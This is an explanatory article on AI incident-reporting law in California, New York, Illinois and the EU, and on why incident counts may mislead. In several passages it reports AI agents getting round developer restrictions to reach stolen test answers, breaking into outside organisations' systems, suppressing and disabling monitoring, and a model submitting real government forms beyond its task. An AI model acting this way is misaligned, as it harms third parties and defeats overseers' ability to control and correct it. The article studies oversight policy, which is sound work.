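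SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

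These conditions exclude some alarming events. For example, if thieves copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the theft led to an injury. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office's form need only ask for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The deadline runs from discovery, so a company that does not look for incidents may have nothing to report, although large developers must publish how they identify them.

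Incident reports to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) are exempt from the state's public records law. Members of the public can also submit them confidentially, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year, and its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The summary will cover the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. Cal OES must review every developer's report but can choose which reports from the public to review, so its workload could affect the number of incidents in the summary.

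According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California does. Both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*), so companies will have to report mostly the same events sooner.

### Why California did not count the breach

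Soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Arnold and Llerena checked it against each part of this definition. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct. But they had injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the category for deception could apply.

An incident falls into that category only if a model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. OpenAI's agents had got round its restrictions and looked for stolen answers to its test. But they may have just been using every available means to finish the task, and it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

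The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. That was arguably true, because OpenAI had wanted to measure hacking in a sealed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to meet, because the breach was far removed from mass casualties.

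They also object that the definition is circular. Officials often need detailed information to find out whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, but under SB 53 a company has to report only after it has answered those questions.

In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. A duty to monitor would be an improvement, but the proposed wording fits the Hugging Face breach so closely that it could miss the next type of incident. For example, agents that took over a public wiki might not compromise any confidential information. Scott Wiener, the state senator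 who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

An incident below the reporting threshold can still lead to a lawsuit. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

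Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This fits SB 53's phrase "subvert the controls or monitoring" more closely than the breach does, and it apparently did not happen in a test. A lawyer could still argue that the agents had deceived nobody or that the risk of a catastrophe had not materially increased. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no breakout had clearly met the law's standard.

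### What OpenAI reported in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply.

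Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The Act has no threshold like SB 53's, which is 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

Legal commentators disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act arguably did not cover this breach, because none of the listed harms occurred. One difficulty is that running code on another company's servers and copying some of its data may not amount to "serious harm to property". The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, which would make this one reportable, but the guidelines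 are not binding.

It is also unclear whether the Act applies while a company is still testing a model. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to lawyers, the Act's exemption for research covers testing. If they are right, a company might have to report a break-in by a released model but not the same break-in by an unreleased one.

OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. But it filed no formal report on two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. One was the takeover of the German wiki. In the other, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm that. Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret "serious incidents" rather narrowly. A count of OpenAI's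 formal reports would include only one of these three events, while a company with a broader interpretation might have reported all of them.

The Commission does not seem to treat the formal reports as a complete record either. It is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission was still asking them how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

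### Zero reports or thousands

Suppose AI models become twice as dangerous from one year to the next, and every type of misbehaviour doubles.

| What the models did | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to get past a security control and failed | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Reached the internet without permission | 40 | 80 |
| Entered another organisation's systems | 6 | 12 |
| Injured someone | 0 | 0 |

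If companies must report only injuries, the count is zero in both years. If they must report break-ins, the count rises from 6 to 12, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time even if the underlying rate stayed the same. If they must report everything, the count doubles from 20,046 to 40,092, which is far too large a change to be due to chance.

However, that last count depends on what companies call an attempt. Suppose agents make five attempts in a typical test run, and in the second year companies start counting each run as one attempt. They would then report about 8,000 failed attempts instead of 40,000. That is almost 60% fewer than in the first year, even though the danger doubled.

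When the threshold for reporting is high, long periods pass with nothing to count. If a disaster severe enough to count happens on average once in 20 years, and the danger then doubles to once in ten, the chance of a year without such a disaster falls only from 95% to 90%. After five years at the higher rate, there would still be a 61% chance that the count was zero. So if California's first summary gives a total of zero, readers will learn very little about whether models became more dangerous in 2026.

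A single episode can also be counted in different ways. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. This would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident under the state laws, but under a broader rule it could count as one incident or 20.

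Lawmakers could leave less room for interpretation by using criteria that are easy to observe, as the rules for refinery leaks and driverless car crashes do. For example, it is easier to establish whether a model ran code on an outside organisation's computer without permission than whether it was "deceptive".

### Duplicates and changing definitions

Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect, one incident could lead to reports in three states and to the AI Office. There may soon be a federal channel too. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, but Hoefer writes that a White House task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Anyone adding up the totals could then count one breach five times. One event can also trigger duties under several EU laws, although the AI Act has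 provisions to limit the overlap, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

Anonymity makes duplicates harder to remove. An outsider reading about an unnamed developer in California's summary may not be able to tell whether another state's total includes the same incident. The governments could solve this by giving each incident a shared reference number, without naming the company. Within California, the Office will also have to match amended reports with the originals, and reports from the public with those from developers.

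Amendments would also make counts from different years harder to compare. If California adopts OpenAI's proposal, the number of reports will probably rise even if models behave no worse, much as recorded deaths in English hospitals more than doubled when the NHS changed its reporting system. Officials could keep the figures comparable by classifying each report under both the old and the new definition for a few years.

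The count can also change while the definition of an incident stays the same. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If the state lowers the threshold of 10^26 operations, more companies will have to report. If it keeps the threshold while developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, incidents involving those models will drop out of the count. SB 53 encourages companies to report them but does not require them to.

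The Office may also let developers instead follow an equivalent federal rule, which need not require reports to California. If all the large developers did so, the state's count could drop to zero even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

Arnold and Llerena want officials to have the power to adjust the reporting rules as they learn which events matter. Some events would become less important to report once experts understood them, and officials could ask about newer hazards instead. This makes sense if the purpose is to discover hazards, but each adjustment would make it harder to compare one year's count with the next.

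### Reports for learning and reports for accountability

In their study of incident reporting in nine industries, Wei and Heim identify seven choices in designing a reporting system. These include the system's policy goal, who sends and receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the people reporting stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. They also distinguish between systems run by regulators and those run by other government agencies.

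The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices about its design. Officials need a company's name and the power to demand a report if they are to hold it accountable, while engineers trying to learn from a failure need a candid account of what went wrong more than they need the name. A company will probably write more cautiously to an agency that can punish it. Partly for this reason, some researchers, including Lee Dixon and Frase (2024) in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining compulsory and voluntary reporting.

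One system can serve both purposes to some extent, as compulsory reporting by American nuclear plants does. A separate article of the EU's AI Act requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's draft guidance on that article lists early warning, accountability, corrective measures and transparency as goals, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). A regulator that wants early warning should prefer quick reports, even though they may be too incomplete for assigning responsibility.

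SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, as a system designed for learning would, but it requires too little information from companies for anyone to learn much. Arnold and Llerena list what investigators would want to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to detect and stop them. A short description would probably leave out most of this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU's rules because they don't require an independent investigation or make developers share lessons across the industry.

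### Near misses and the cost of reporting them

GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that governments make companies report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue for reporting before anyone gets hurt. If companies have to report only deaths and enormous losses, they will mostly tell the government about events it already knows of.

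Voluntary disclosure has also been slow. When OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and Google told the public almost two months later, after a newspaper asked for comment.

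Reporting can take time away from fixing the problem, so Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report once the company has dealt with the incident. For less urgent events, companies could send periodic reports. Lawmakers would also have to choose carefully what triggers the duty to report. If a company had to report only what it found in its own risk assessments, and no law set a minimum standard for those assessments, it could avoid reporting incidents by assessing less.

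Liability is harder to deal with. Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure about disabled monitoring, and other companies' lawyers may conclude that it is safer to write less. The Commission has tried to reassure developers that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI proposes pilot schemes for *safe harbours*, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. These would probably increase the reporting fraction, but they could also protect a reckless company, so lawmakers would give up some accountability for better information.

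A low threshold could also overwhelm the agency with reports. Companies could plausibly file 20,000 a year, given the tens of thousands of incidents that Axios described. If an official spent an hour on each, reading them would take about 11 people working full time. A report of a serious near miss might wait for months behind thousands of reports of failed attempts to reach a website.

Officials therefore need a way to decide which reports to examine first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls choosing this method one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report also expects serious incidents to become more frequent and urges the state to make sure it gets enough information about them.

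Triage could improve the statistics if the Office examined every case in which a model entered an outside organisation's systems, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose it read 200 of 20,000 reports that companies had graded as minor and found that four were serious. It could estimate that about 400 of the 20,000 were serious, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 1,000. The estimate would be imprecise, but it would not depend on how companies graded their own incidents.
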